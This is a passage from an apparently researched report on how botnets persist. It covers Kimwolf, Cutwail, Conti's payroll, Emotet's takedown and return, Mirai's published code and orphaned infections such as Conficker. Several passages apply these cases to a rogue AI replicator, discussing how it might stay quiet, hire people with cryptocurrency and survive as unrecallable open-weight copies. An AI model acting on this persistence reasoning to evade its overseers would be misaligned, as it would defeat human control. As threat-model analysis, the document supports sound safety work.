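| XCPE | Ad fraud, proxies | 1.3 million devices | Several years, to October 2026 |
| Aisuru | Attacks, later also proxies | 700,000 devices | August 2024 to March 2026 |
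| Kimwolf | Attacks, proxies, paid app installations | 2 million devices | October 2025 to March 2026 |

Kimwolf also drew attention to the quieter businesses it exploited. Google acted against IPIDEA's domains less than four weeks after Synthient's disclosure, according to *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (Reuters, 2026). In July, Google and the FBI moved against another proxy network, NetNut (Google, 2026). *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links NetNut to infections with attack malware. Synthient's work on Kimwolf led Hollywood's trade association to join it in taking TV boxes apart, and Google later credited Synthient with helping against XCPE. A proxy network's operator can keep its own software quiet, but its customers may still attract investigators.

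### How the record favours quiet malware

The table probably exaggerates how much stealth helps. Defenders notice a loud botnet almost immediately, so the record includes loud botnets that lasted only weeks. They may never notice a quiet one that fails early. Suppose that defenders have a 1% chance each week of discovering a given quiet botnet. They would find one that lasts four weeks with a probability of

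1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 4%

but one that lasts four years, or 208 weeks, with a probability of

1 − 0.99^208 ≈ 88%

Even if short-lived and long-lived quiet botnets were equally common, the long-lived ones would appear in the record about 22 times as often. The record also omits undiscovered botnets, so it is poor evidence of how long a typical quiet botnet lasts. Stronger reasons to think that stealth helps malware persist are that an owner who notices an infection can remove it, and that Aisuru's operators added a quieter business after their attacks had drawn a response.

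### What a lasting replicator would give up

A self-copying program that had to last for years to achieve its goal would do better to cause little visible harm, use little of each machine's capacity and spread slowly. This applies to an AI agent as much as to scripted malware, but spreading slowly has a drawback. The quiet strain in the example took three months to reach a size that the loud one passed within a week. During that time, owners might patch the flaw it depended on, perhaps because another attack had drawn attention to it. Adylkuzz faced this risk once WannaCry began exploiting the same flaw.

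Staying quiet also limits income, because earning more requires using each machine harder or using more machines, and both leave traces. BADBOX 3.0 hid its ads from the owners of the TV boxes, but its traffic was still visible in the advertising market. At its peak it generated about 40 billion ad requests a day, more than 4% of the connected-TV traffic that HUMAN observed. Zorz notes that one group of fake apps stood out because nearly all its requests came from a few cheap device models.

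An AI agent would find it harder to keep its resource use low than a proxy program, which needs only some spare bandwidth. Running a large model uses much of the capacity of expensive processors, whose owners are likely to check what they are paying for. An agent that could achieve its goal in a few days would also have less reason to stay quiet because, like ransomware, it would lose little if defenders found it afterwards.

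## The people who run malware, and the return of Emotet

A botnet shrinks unless someone maintains it, because people replace infected computers, antivirus companies learn to recognise the malware's files and hosting companies close its servers. Seized servers, leaked messages and interviews with operators show how much work it takes to make up these losses.

### Keeping a spam botnet supplied

In August 2010, hosting companies gave researchers access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet that had sent almost half of the world's spam at its peak the year before. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, found that a core group ran the servers and rented them to other spammers, who managed their campaigns through a website in Russian or English. Customers had an instruction manual and a support team. They could also run each message through a common spam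 filter and adjust it until it passed.

Infected machines quickly lost their value to spammers. Mail providers use blacklists of addresses that send spam, so a bot's messages are less likely to arrive once its address is listed. About 46% of Cutwail's bots were on at least one blacklist within three hours of coming online, and 90% within about 18 hours. Botnets also lost machines altogether, sometimes half of them in a day, according to members of a private forum for spammers.

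Cutwail had about 121,000 addresses online on an average day. If it had lost half of them every day and nobody had replaced any, then after 17 days it would have had

121,000 × 0.5^17 ≈ 0.9

or less than one. To stay the same size, it would have needed about 60,000 new machines a day. Sellers on the forum charged about $13 per thousand infected computers in Asia and $125 per thousand in the United States, so the replacements would have cost between about $800 and $7,600 a day. That is a worst case, and some of the missing machines were probably just switched off. Cutwail's operators could afford regular purchases in any case. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated their profit since June 2009 at $1.7 million to $4.2 million.

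Spammers also had to maintain their address lists. More than half of Cutwail's delivery errors came from email addresses that did not exist. *Master of Puppets* (2015), a later study of Cutwail's server code, describes how bots reported these errors to the spammers, who could then delete the dead addresses. Researchers had proposed that mail servers send false errors to known bots, so that spammers would delete working addresses as well.

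### The routine work behind criminal services

For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied posts on cybercrime forums and interviewed people who ran booters, websites that sell attacks that knock other people offline. The interviewees spent most of their time on support and maintenance, such as renting and configuring servers, moving to a new host after a ban and answering customers' complaints. Few of the groups had the skill to automate this work, and hosting and payment companies kept closing their accounts.

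The work earned little respect from other hackers, and people burned out. One booter provider lost all motivation after almost a year. Someone else wrote in a chat channel, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it," referring to malware that infects household devices. Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its customers after one left. Some booters avoided part of the work by reselling the capacity of larger services, so a few administrators kept many booters running. One provider said 70% of the service's attack power came from other sites.

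Malware code was sometimes worth less than the work of maintaining it. Criminals originally paid several thousand dollars for a copy of Zeus, a program for stealing banking details. After its source code leaked, they no longer had to buy it, but many still needed help to use it. Sellers began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it.

Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021, had many of the same problems as Collier and colleagues' interviewees, who were mostly low-skilled people running small services.

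### Conti's staff and payroll

Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later, an anonymous Twitter account began publishing the group's internal messages. Most accounts attribute the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher, but The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* attributes it to Ukrainian members of the gang. The largest archive contained more than 168,000 messages spanning 20 months, with a gap of about ten weeks.

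The account also leaked files about TrickBot, a loader that Conti used to get into victims' networks. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, found that about 18% of the TrickBot aliases also appeared in Conti's main chat. US prosecutors had already described TrickBot's division of labour among developers, managers who hired staff and obtained servers, "crypters" who disguised the malware, and spammers who sent it out. Conti had similar roles. A Conti manager known as Mango sent the group's leader, Stern, the following monthly salary budget.

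| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Gray and colleagues think this was only one part of Conti. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that the gang had 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 by the end of the month. README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* treats the 62 as one of five or six teams. It also cites an estimate that Conti cost $6 million a year to run.

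Staff worked five-day weeks on staggered schedules, so somebody was always available to fix the botnet or negotiate with a victim. One of the most repetitive jobs was checking that antivirus software still missed the gang's malware. Bentley, the manager in charge, told a new employee that Microsoft updated Windows Defender about every four hours and that testers had to repeat their checks each time. If Defender caught a file, a crypter repackaged it and the testers tried again. The Storm botnet's operators had also repackaged its malware on their end, but Conti's messages show how much of this work people did by hand.

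Other employees looked after the servers. In November 2021, one called Carter asked for bitcoin to pay for four new servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals. Such requests appeared several times a week. In September 2020, Carter had told Stern that somebody had forgotten to pay for a domain and that the gang had probably lost the bots that depended on it. Conti could thus lose machines through a missed payment, without the worldwide effort by registries that defenders had to organize to block Conficker's domains.

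Conti recruited constantly because many low-level employees left and the gang sometimes fired staff after a security breach. It advertised on ordinary Russian job sites as well as criminal forums. Recruiters told some applicants that the company tested the security of big clients, and some employees did not know the company's name or what it really did. They received their pay in cryptocurrency and communicated through encrypted chat. An AI agent with money might be able to hire people the same way.

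Labour was also Conti's largest identifiable expense. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that staff had given for salaries and $3.8 million to addresses for reimbursements, which covered tools and services. Another $5.4 million went to addresses used for both. They traced $77.9 million in income to Conti, though much of it went to affiliates, the partners who carried out the attacks.

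### A stable core and a changing workforce

Conti could replace most of its workers. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) examined when each of 450 user accounts sent or received messages in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*. The most active quarter of accounts appeared early in each phase of the gang's history, while less active ones kept appearing throughout. Some people had more than one account, so the study cannot measure staff turnover exactly, but the pattern is consistent with complaints about attrition in the messages.

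The study also describes how Conti moved its staff to a new chat server. On 22 October 2021, an account called "defender" began sending people the new address and asking them to confirm that they had switched. Of the 168 copies of this message in the archive, 139 went out within four minutes. But some of the most active members kept using the old server, and Cornell and colleagues date the main change in the gang's communications to about 1 December. Conti therefore relied on many people to complete a move that one person had started.

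Gray and colleagues identified the five accounts with the most contacts, including "defender", as managers. They concluded that Conti's most important members were the people who supervised the work, paid salaries and approved expenses, rather than the most gifted hackers.

### Emotet's business

One of those managers went by Buza. According to Krebs on Security, Conti's members used that name for Emotet, a separate botnet with more than 50 programmers. Gray and colleagues instead describe Buza as the leader of a team of programmers within Conti. Conti and Emotet worked together so closely that they are hard to distinguish in their chats.

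Researchers discovered Emotet in 2014, when it was a banking trojan, a type of malware that steals banking details. Its operators later turned it into a loader and sold access to the machines it infected. Customers used that access to install TrickBot, Ryuk ransomware and many other programs. Emotet usually arrived by email in a Word document that asked the reader to enable macros, the small programs a document can contain. Once it was on a few computers in an organisation, it could spread to others on the same network.

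Emotet's C2 servers were arranged in tiers, and the bots did not contact the top tier directly. The operators ran three separate botnets, which researchers called Epochs 1, 2 and 3. They often delivered the malware through hacked websites without the owners' knowledge. WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) describes how Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) traced the group's money. The group moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure, or about $21,000 a month, which was a seventh of Mango's monthly salary budget at Conti.

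### The police update of January 2021

After nearly two years of mapping Emotet's servers, police took at least 700 of them offline in an operation on 26 January 2021. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the countries involved as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021) reports that the authorities thought they had to act simultaneously to stop the operators from rebuilding the network.

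The police also used Emotet's own update system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their countries with their own file, which infected computers were due to download during a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators, and they connected to servers under police control instead. Conficker's defenders controlled domains but could not send such an update because they lacked the author's signing key.

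The servers held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers apparently infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. On 25 April 2021 (Perseus, *Emotet is back*, 2021), a module that police had distributed in January removed Emotet from the infected machines. This went further than most takedowns and depended on legal powers that private defenders do not have.

But the police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, such as TrickBot, so a computer could still be infected after the cleanup. The police also did not capture everyone involved. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian officers searched properties and identified two participants, but Eurojust's announcement mentioned no arrests.

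### Back through TrickBot

On the evening of Sunday, 14 November 2021, the German security company G DATA noticed TrickBot trying to install an unfamiliar file on machines the company used to monitor TrickBot. The file contained Emotet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, researchers at the security company Check Point, also found TrickBot installing Emotet, for the first time since the takedown. Emotet had for years installed TrickBot on its victims' computers. It is unknown how many of the computers on which TrickBot was now installing Emotet had been infected by Emotet before.

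New spam followed the next day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* (2021) describes messages that looked like replies in real email conversations, which the operators had presumably stolen from earlier victims. Cleaning those victims' computers would not have removed the operators' copies. Vumetric's *Emotet stages a comeback via Trickbot and spam* (2021) reports that the malware also now used a different encryption method to hide its data, which suggests that whoever revived Emotet could modify its code.

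The revived botnet grew quickly at first, as ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) describes. In March 2022 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, put it at about 130,000 machines. That was 8% of the 1.6 million counted before the takedown, but the earlier count covered more than nine months and the later one less than four. The new botnet had gained about 35,000 machines a month, roughly a fifth of the earlier rate of about 170,000.

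Emotet never returned to steady operation at its former size. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office documents from the internet, and Emotet had usually infected computers through such macros. The operators tried other file types and stopped sending spam for months at a time. They resumed in November 2022 and again in March 2023, when they also used malicious OneNote notebooks. The last well-documented campaigns date from that spring. Microsoft's change may therefore have done more lasting damage to Emotet than the takedown, though it's hard to separate their effects.

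### How far people explain the return

Emotet could return because enough people who knew how to run it were still free, somebody still had the code, and TrickBot's operators could put it on machines they already controlled. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the security company AdvIntel, which thought Conti's operators had been a major influence on Emotet's return. Ransomware gangs such as Conti had a reason to help, because they needed a regular supply of new victims and Emotet had been one of the best sources.

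Other histories also suggest that gangs' resilience depends more on their people than on any particular botnet. Members of the group behind Dyre, another banking trojan, moved to TrickBot after a takedown in 2015. Ryuk's operators had largely moved to Conti by mid-2020. TrickBot and Conti also recovered from US action against their infrastructure later that year. Each time, people kept their skills and contacts and could start again with new software or servers.

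Conti's end is a partial exception, because it followed the leak that exposed the group's secrets and managers rather than an attack on its servers. Within three months of the leak, Conti had given up its name. But according to Tech Newsday (2022), citing AdvIntel, its members joined smaller gangs, which kept their own names and gained experienced staff. The members could do this because they knew and trusted one another, and the leak had not broken up those relationships.

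Governments have since pursued individual members, but slowly. In February 2023 the United States and United Kingdom sanctioned seven people linked to TrickBot, including Bentley. The European Union sanctioned Vitaly Kovalev, whom authorities identify as Stern, on 14 July 2026, according to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security reports. Sanctions make it harder to receive and spend money, but they don't put anyone in prison. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that a man named Lytvynenko pleaded guilty in 2026 to developing malware for Conti, which he had joined in September 2021.

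Still, having experienced operators at large was not enough to keep Emotet running. They had no visible botnet for almost ten months after the takedown, and they needed computers infected by another gang's malware, TrickBot, to return. If police had removed TrickBot as well, Emotet's operators could have bought access to infected computers elsewhere or started again with spam, but that would probably have taken longer. The takedown also spared potential victims during those months, even if ransomware gangs reached some of them in other ways.

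### Malware that needed little upkeep

Malware can survive with little or no work from the people who run it. The strongest example is Sality, whose P2P network lasted 18 years with little attention from its operator. Conficker also stayed on millions of computers after its author had stopped updating it.

Neither case shows that a business like Emotet's could run without staff. Sality fell from about 4 million infections in 2015 to 15,000 in August 2026. If the two counts are comparable, it lost half its machines about every 17 months. Cutwail's operators worked in a trade where a botnet could lose half its machines in a day. Sality could decline slowly because it remained on computers that nobody cleaned, and its operator seems to have accepted a small income.

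Emotet's and Conti's customers and affiliates wanted access to organisations that could pay large ransoms. Those organisations were more likely to have current antivirus software and staff who would notice an intrusion, so the malware had to keep changing to remain useful. How much upkeep malware needs therefore depends largely on which machines it has to keep infected. A rogue AI that could run only on expensive, closely watched servers would need upkeep more like Emotet's than Sality's.

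## Mirai and the variants built from its published code

Mirai infected security cameras, digital video recorders, home routers and other cheap devices, and its operators used them to flood websites and online services with traffic. One of its authors posted the code on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016, and it has been available to anyone since. Emotet's return, by contrast, depended on a small group of people who still had its code and knew how to run it.

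### How Mirai spread

Many of these devices accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old service for typing commands on another machine, and still had their factory-set username and password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how Mirai exploited this. An infected device tried internet addresses at random. When a device answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device sent that pair and the new device's address to a report server. A separate loader program then logged in, checked what type of processor the device had and installed a version of Mirai that would run on it.

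Mirai was not quite a worm, because its bots found new victims but relied on the operator's loader to infect them. A copy of the Morris worm, by contrast, could infect another computer by itself.

After installation, the malware deleted its own file and ran only in memory. As with Code Red, a restart removed it, but the device could soon catch it again. Between August 2016 and February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 116.2 billion Mirai probes aimed at 4.7 million addresses, which is one per address about every 12 minutes. If a device's password was on the list and Mirai was equally likely to try any pair, each visit had a 10 in 62 chance of success, or about 16%. The average time to reinfection would then be

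12 minutes ÷ 0.16 ≈ 75 minutes

The estimate is rough because the scanning rate varied and some later versions looked for other services. Still, it shows why owners had to change the password as well as restart the device.

### Counting the infected devices

The 4.7 million addresses belonged to a network telescope, a block of addresses that researchers monitor for unsolicited traffic. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because its developers had saved effort by putting the target's address where a random number normally goes. Chance alone would have produced about 86 probes with this pattern in the whole dataset.

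The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of devices, so Antonakakis and colleagues counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour. The count peaked at about 600,000. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware, many from decoy devices. The internet company Akamai contributed a program that imitated a bot and recorded the commands it received.

Mirai's first scan came from a single server on 1 August 2016 and lasted about two hours. About 40 minutes after it ended, the botnet appeared, with 834 devices scanning within a minute and 11,000 infected within ten. After 20 hours it had infected 64,500. The number of infected devices initially doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices' slow connections, the need to guess passwords or a bottleneck at the loader may have slowed the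 spread. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate.

Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after someone added an attack on a flaw in home routers. That attack caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, which quickly patched its customers' routers through automatic updates. By late February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. The number on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5% since September, which suggests that some providers had acted against the malware.

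### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

On 21 September 2016, Mirai attacked the Krebs on Security website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. Of the 12,847 attacking addresses in a sample from Akamai, 96.4% matched devices that Antonakakis and colleagues had seen running Mirai's scans. An attack on OVH, a hosting company, reached nearly 1,000 gigabits per second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

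The attack on Dyn on 21 October affected far more people. Dyn ran part of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and its customers included Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Many users could not reach those sites even though their servers were working. About 71% of the attacking addresses matched Mirai bots, so other machines may have taken part. Some of the attack commands were aimed at PlayStation's servers, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally.

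The original botnet carried out the attacks on Krebs and OVH. A separate group of command-and-control servers sent the orders to attack Dyn three weeks after the code became public.

### The release and what others did with the code

Paras Jha, one of Mirai's three creators, published its code. eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks* quotes a court document that gives the motive as "plausible deniability". Once the code was public, having a copy no longer proved that a person had written it.

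Over the next five months, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of C2 servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, but they could not prove that each had a different operator. New versions had longer or different password lists, attacked flaws in routers or were harder for researchers to analyze. One briefly used a domain generation algorithm. The table compares four of the five largest groups by how often devices at one large US internet provider looked up their domains, which is only a rough guide to their size.

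| Group | Most lookups in a day | Known attacks | Changes to the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Dyn, gaming services | None found |
| 1 | 58,335 | Krebs, OVH | The original botnet |
| 2 | 36,378 | Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company | Router attacks, a DGA, fewer excluded addresses |
| 7 | 9,467 | Various websites | Router attacks |

Adding features did not guarantee growth. Group 6 had the most lookups, though its malware did not visibly develop. Group 23 kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th out of 33.

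Mirai's code stayed in circulation despite arrests. In January 2017, Krebs on Security (2017) named Jha and Josiah White as Mirai's likely authors, and police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack a month later. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* reports that Jha, White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty on 8 December 2017 to operating Mirai, and that other criminals had been using variants since Jha posted the code. After Mirai, Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 other devices between December 2016 and February 2017 and used them mainly for advertising fraud.

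### Rivals on the same devices

Mirai shut down any competing malware it found running on a device. It also closed the service it had used to get in, so that nobody else could log in the same way. After Mirai's code was published, its variants did this to one another. Operators also attacked each other's servers. Of the 484 addresses from which command-and-control servers sent attack orders, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. Vigilantes later released programs to take over the same devices.

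The growth model for a single botnet shows what this competition does to the total. Let I be the number of devices infected by all the botnets together and I_j the number infected by botnet j. If the botnets all have the same infection rate β and removal rate γ, each one follows

dI_j/dt = βI_j(1 − I/N) − γI_j

Adding these equations together gives

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

which is the equation for a single botnet. The total therefore levels off at the same N(1 − γ/β), however many operators there are. Ten people running the same code have to share the devices that one of them could have had alone. Evicting a rival moves a device from one botnet to another but does not change the total.

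An operator can gain on rivals by infecting devices faster (a higher β) or keeping them longer (a lower γ). In this model, the botnet with the highest ratio of β to γ eventually displaces the others. An operator can also raise N, the number of devices that can be infected, by finding a way into devices that nobody could reach before. The record from 2016 broadly fits the model. Publishing the code produced many new botnets, but the total number of infected devices rose well above 300,000 only when one of these botnets began attacking a new group of routers.

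### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru is the most powerful botnet that researchers generally trace back to Mirai. In October 2025 somebody used it to start Kimwolf, which could get inside home networks and reach devices that Mirai's random scanning could not, such as digital photo frames. Krebs on Security reports that the operators of several other botnets then copied this method and competed for the same devices.

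Estimates of the botnets' sizes vary widely. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against traffic floods, put Aisuru at 1 to 4 million infected machines (Yoachimik and Pacheco, *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*), compared with the 700,000 reported elsewhere. US prosecutors put Kimwolf at more than a million devices, while Krebs on Security had reported 2 million.

The attacks themselves are easier to measure. Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, describes an attack linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf that reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. It was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. If 1 to 4 million devices took part, each sent an average of 8 to 31 megabits per second. If all 200,000 to 300,000 Mirai bots had joined the Krebs attack, each would have sent an average of 2 to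 3 megabits per second. The increase probably came from both more devices and faster connections.

The 19 March 2026 takedown of Aisuru and Kimwolf also covered two competing botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* attributes more than 200,000 attack orders to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad.

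Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on 20 May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. US prosecutors had charged him under seal on 10 April, according to Alaska Native News. Krebs on Security had publicly named him in February, as it had named Jha and White nine years earlier.

### After the March seizures

The largest attacks did not immediately become rarer. Cloudflare blocked 935 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first half of 2026, 805 of them in the second quarter, after the seizures.

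| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| First (seizures on 19 March) | 130 |
| Second | 805 |
| Third | 251 |

In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare suggests that the fall from 805 to 251 may reflect the action against the four botnets. The timing makes it doubtful that this fully explains the fall, because the number had first risen sixfold, and the third-quarter figure was still nearly twice the first-quarter figure. Other operators may have taken over the devices that the four botnets lost, or attackers may have found other sources of traffic. An international operation in April against services that sell such attacks may also have contributed to the fall.

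Smaller attacks kept increasing. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on network infrastructure in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Traffic it classified as Mirai, whose code was by then ten years old, peaked in August at 57 petabytes, or 57 million gigabytes. Cloudflare equates this to 46.5% of the quarter's total, but it is about 21% of the 272.6 petabytes Cloudflare reports as that total.

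Programmers were still building on Mirai's code. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a translation of an analysis by the security company Fortinet, describes a botnet active since July that reuses Mirai's code for flooding targets with traffic. Evooo1Bot adds an encrypted command-and-control channel and a proxy module, and it exploits ten known flaws, the oldest recorded in 2007. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, emphasises the use of victims' devices as proxies, a business that Aisuru's operators had also entered. Nozomi Networks' *Tengu* describes another descendant that, unlike the original Mirai, can survive a restart and resist removal.

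The old methods still work because devices have not improved enough. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that routers and cameras were still the main targets in December 2026 and that attackers were still trying a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. Like Mirai, FlyLegit, a botnet active since late 2025, spreads through weak Telnet passwords and ends competing programs. *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (IntelFusions, 2026) counts about 2,015 active bots in mainland China over six days in September. It does not link the botnet to Mirai's code, and similar methods alone are weak evidence that FlyLegit descends from Mirai.

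### What publication changed

Once the code was public, Mirai no longer depended on its creators. Within weeks other people were running their own versions, which the creators' guilty pleas in 2017 could not stop. Publication also reduced the skill a newcomer needed, as suggested by the success of group 6, which apparently used the code unmodified. An operator still had to rent servers and keep them online, but no longer had to write a scanner, a loader or attack tools.

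It is hard to say how many later botnets would not have existed without the release of Mirai's code. Mirai itself developed from BASHLITE, an earlier family that guessed passwords from a shorter list, and vulnerable devices would have attracted other programmers anyway. Kimwolf's most important advance, its route past home firewalls, was not in the code that Jha posted. Publication also helped defenders. Antonakakis and colleagues used the code to work out how to track the botnet, and every variant that kept Mirai's distinctive probes remained easy to recognise.

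Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight AI model, just as nobody could recall Mirai's code, and the copies would keep working even if the developer were prosecuted or shut down. Other people can also modify the model, as they did with Mirai. But Mirai was a finished attack tool that could run on a camera, whereas a model needs other software and, if it is large, much better hardware. Another difference is that most people who download a model have lawful uses for it. However, rivalry might limit AI agents less than it limited Mirai's variants, which fought over devices because different people ran them. Copies of one model pursuing the same goal would have little reason to evict each other.

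## Infections that outlast their authors

Mirai survived its creators' arrest because other people ran their own versions of it. An orphaned infection, by contrast, stays active with nobody running it, after its operator has left or lost control. Conficker's author released nothing new after April 2009, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still had the worm about six years after it appeared.

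### How an infection survives unattended

Conficker kept infecting machines after defenders cut its author off from most of the botnet in early 2009. In a typical country, the number of infections peaked around the end of 2010.

Mozi, a botnet of routers and cameras, also kept spreading after somebody used its own signing key to shut it down in 2023. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Half of the infections they tracked lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was two days. The botnet therefore has to infect several thousand devices a day to stay the same size. It can do this without an operator because each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it to new victims.

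A few long-lasting devices hold Mozi's network together. Only 83 were active throughout the measurements, but 71% of the other devices had listed them as peers. New victims also keep appearing. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mozi's code had not changed, so Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. It is unclear how much the 2023 shutdown achieved. Mohammed and colleagues' daily count is similar to counts in studies from 2019 and 2022, but ESET was tracking more than 200,000 bots shortly before the shutdown.

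Other infections last because the machines are hard to clean. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes the computers that control factories, refineries and power plants. A refinery may still use a Windows XP system from 2003, because replacing it requires the supplier's approval, a long shutdown and perhaps millions of dollars. Even an approved patch may have to wait for a shutdown that comes once or twice a year. Current antivirus programs often cannot run on such old systems, and older antivirus programs no longer receive updates. Dragos, the industrial security company where Carhart and Hoff work, often finds 10 to 70 different old infections at one site. Unlike Mirai's variants, these programs do not remove one another.

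Malware can still reach a network that is disconnected from the internet, because engineers carry USB drives between machines and suppliers' technicians bring laptops they have used at other sites. In 2008, a removable drive carried a worm called Gammima to laptops on the International Space Station. Restoring a backup can also bring an infection back. Sality hides inside ordinary program files, so a cleanup team has to check every shared drive, backup and USB stick, and one missed file can start the infection again.

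Cleaning can also be riskier than waiting, since an unplanned restart may stop a physical process. Carhart adds in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) that some badly handled cleanups have almost put companies out of business. Carhart and Hoff offer owners three options, one of which is to leave the malware in place, document the risk and monitor it.

### Conficker's decline, country by country

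Asghari and colleagues used records from Conficker's sinkholes covering February 2009 to September 2014. Because Conficker's author had abandoned the botnet, changes in its size mostly reflected how fast people cleaned or replaced their machines.

The sinkholes logged 223 million internet addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013, far more than any estimate of the number of infected computers. A computer whose address changes is counted more than once, and how much this inflates the total varies by country. Providers typically give a customer a new address every 24 hours in Germany, but only after months in the Netherlands. A thousand infected computers that stayed on for a week would therefore produce about 7,000 addresses in Germany and 1,000 in the Netherlands.

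To limit this error, the researchers counted addresses hour by hour and averaged the results. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it shows how quickly the total is falling. Counting addresses can also understate infections, because all the computers in a home or office may share one address. Indian providers put so many customers behind shared addresses that the researchers left India out.

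Across 62 countries, the hourly infection count at its peak ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest and more than 50% in the fastest.

Part of the difference between countries' peaks came from how many people used Windows XP and Vista, which Conficker could infect. Two other factors explained 78% of the remaining variation. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as similar countries with little of it, perhaps because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Countries with less developed computing and internet access had peaks 2.2 times as high as more developed ones. These are correlations, and they concern how many machines the worm infected rather than how quickly owners removed it.

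To speed up removal, governments and industry groups had set up national anti-botnet centres in Germany, Japan, Australia, Ireland, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Finland had run a similar programme since 2005. These centres typically collected the addresses of infected machines, asked internet providers to warn affected customers, and offered help with cleaning.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the centres made a difference. A test comparing rates of decline in countries with and without them gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. With so few centres, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Staff in Germany also told the researchers that much of the country's work on Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010.

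Most infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, so the centres had not simply targeted the wrong networks. Providers may have ignored the warnings because they considered a botnet without an operator harmless. Two North American providers did contact customers, but reported that some repeatedly ignored the notices and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Yet a machine that still had Conficker was often open to other malware. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when the lists were compared day by day, which reduces the effect of changing addresses.

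### Calculating a half-life

If an infection shrinks by a constant percentage each year, two counts are enough to estimate its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its machines. For counts N₁ and N₂ taken t years apart, the half-life is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₂)

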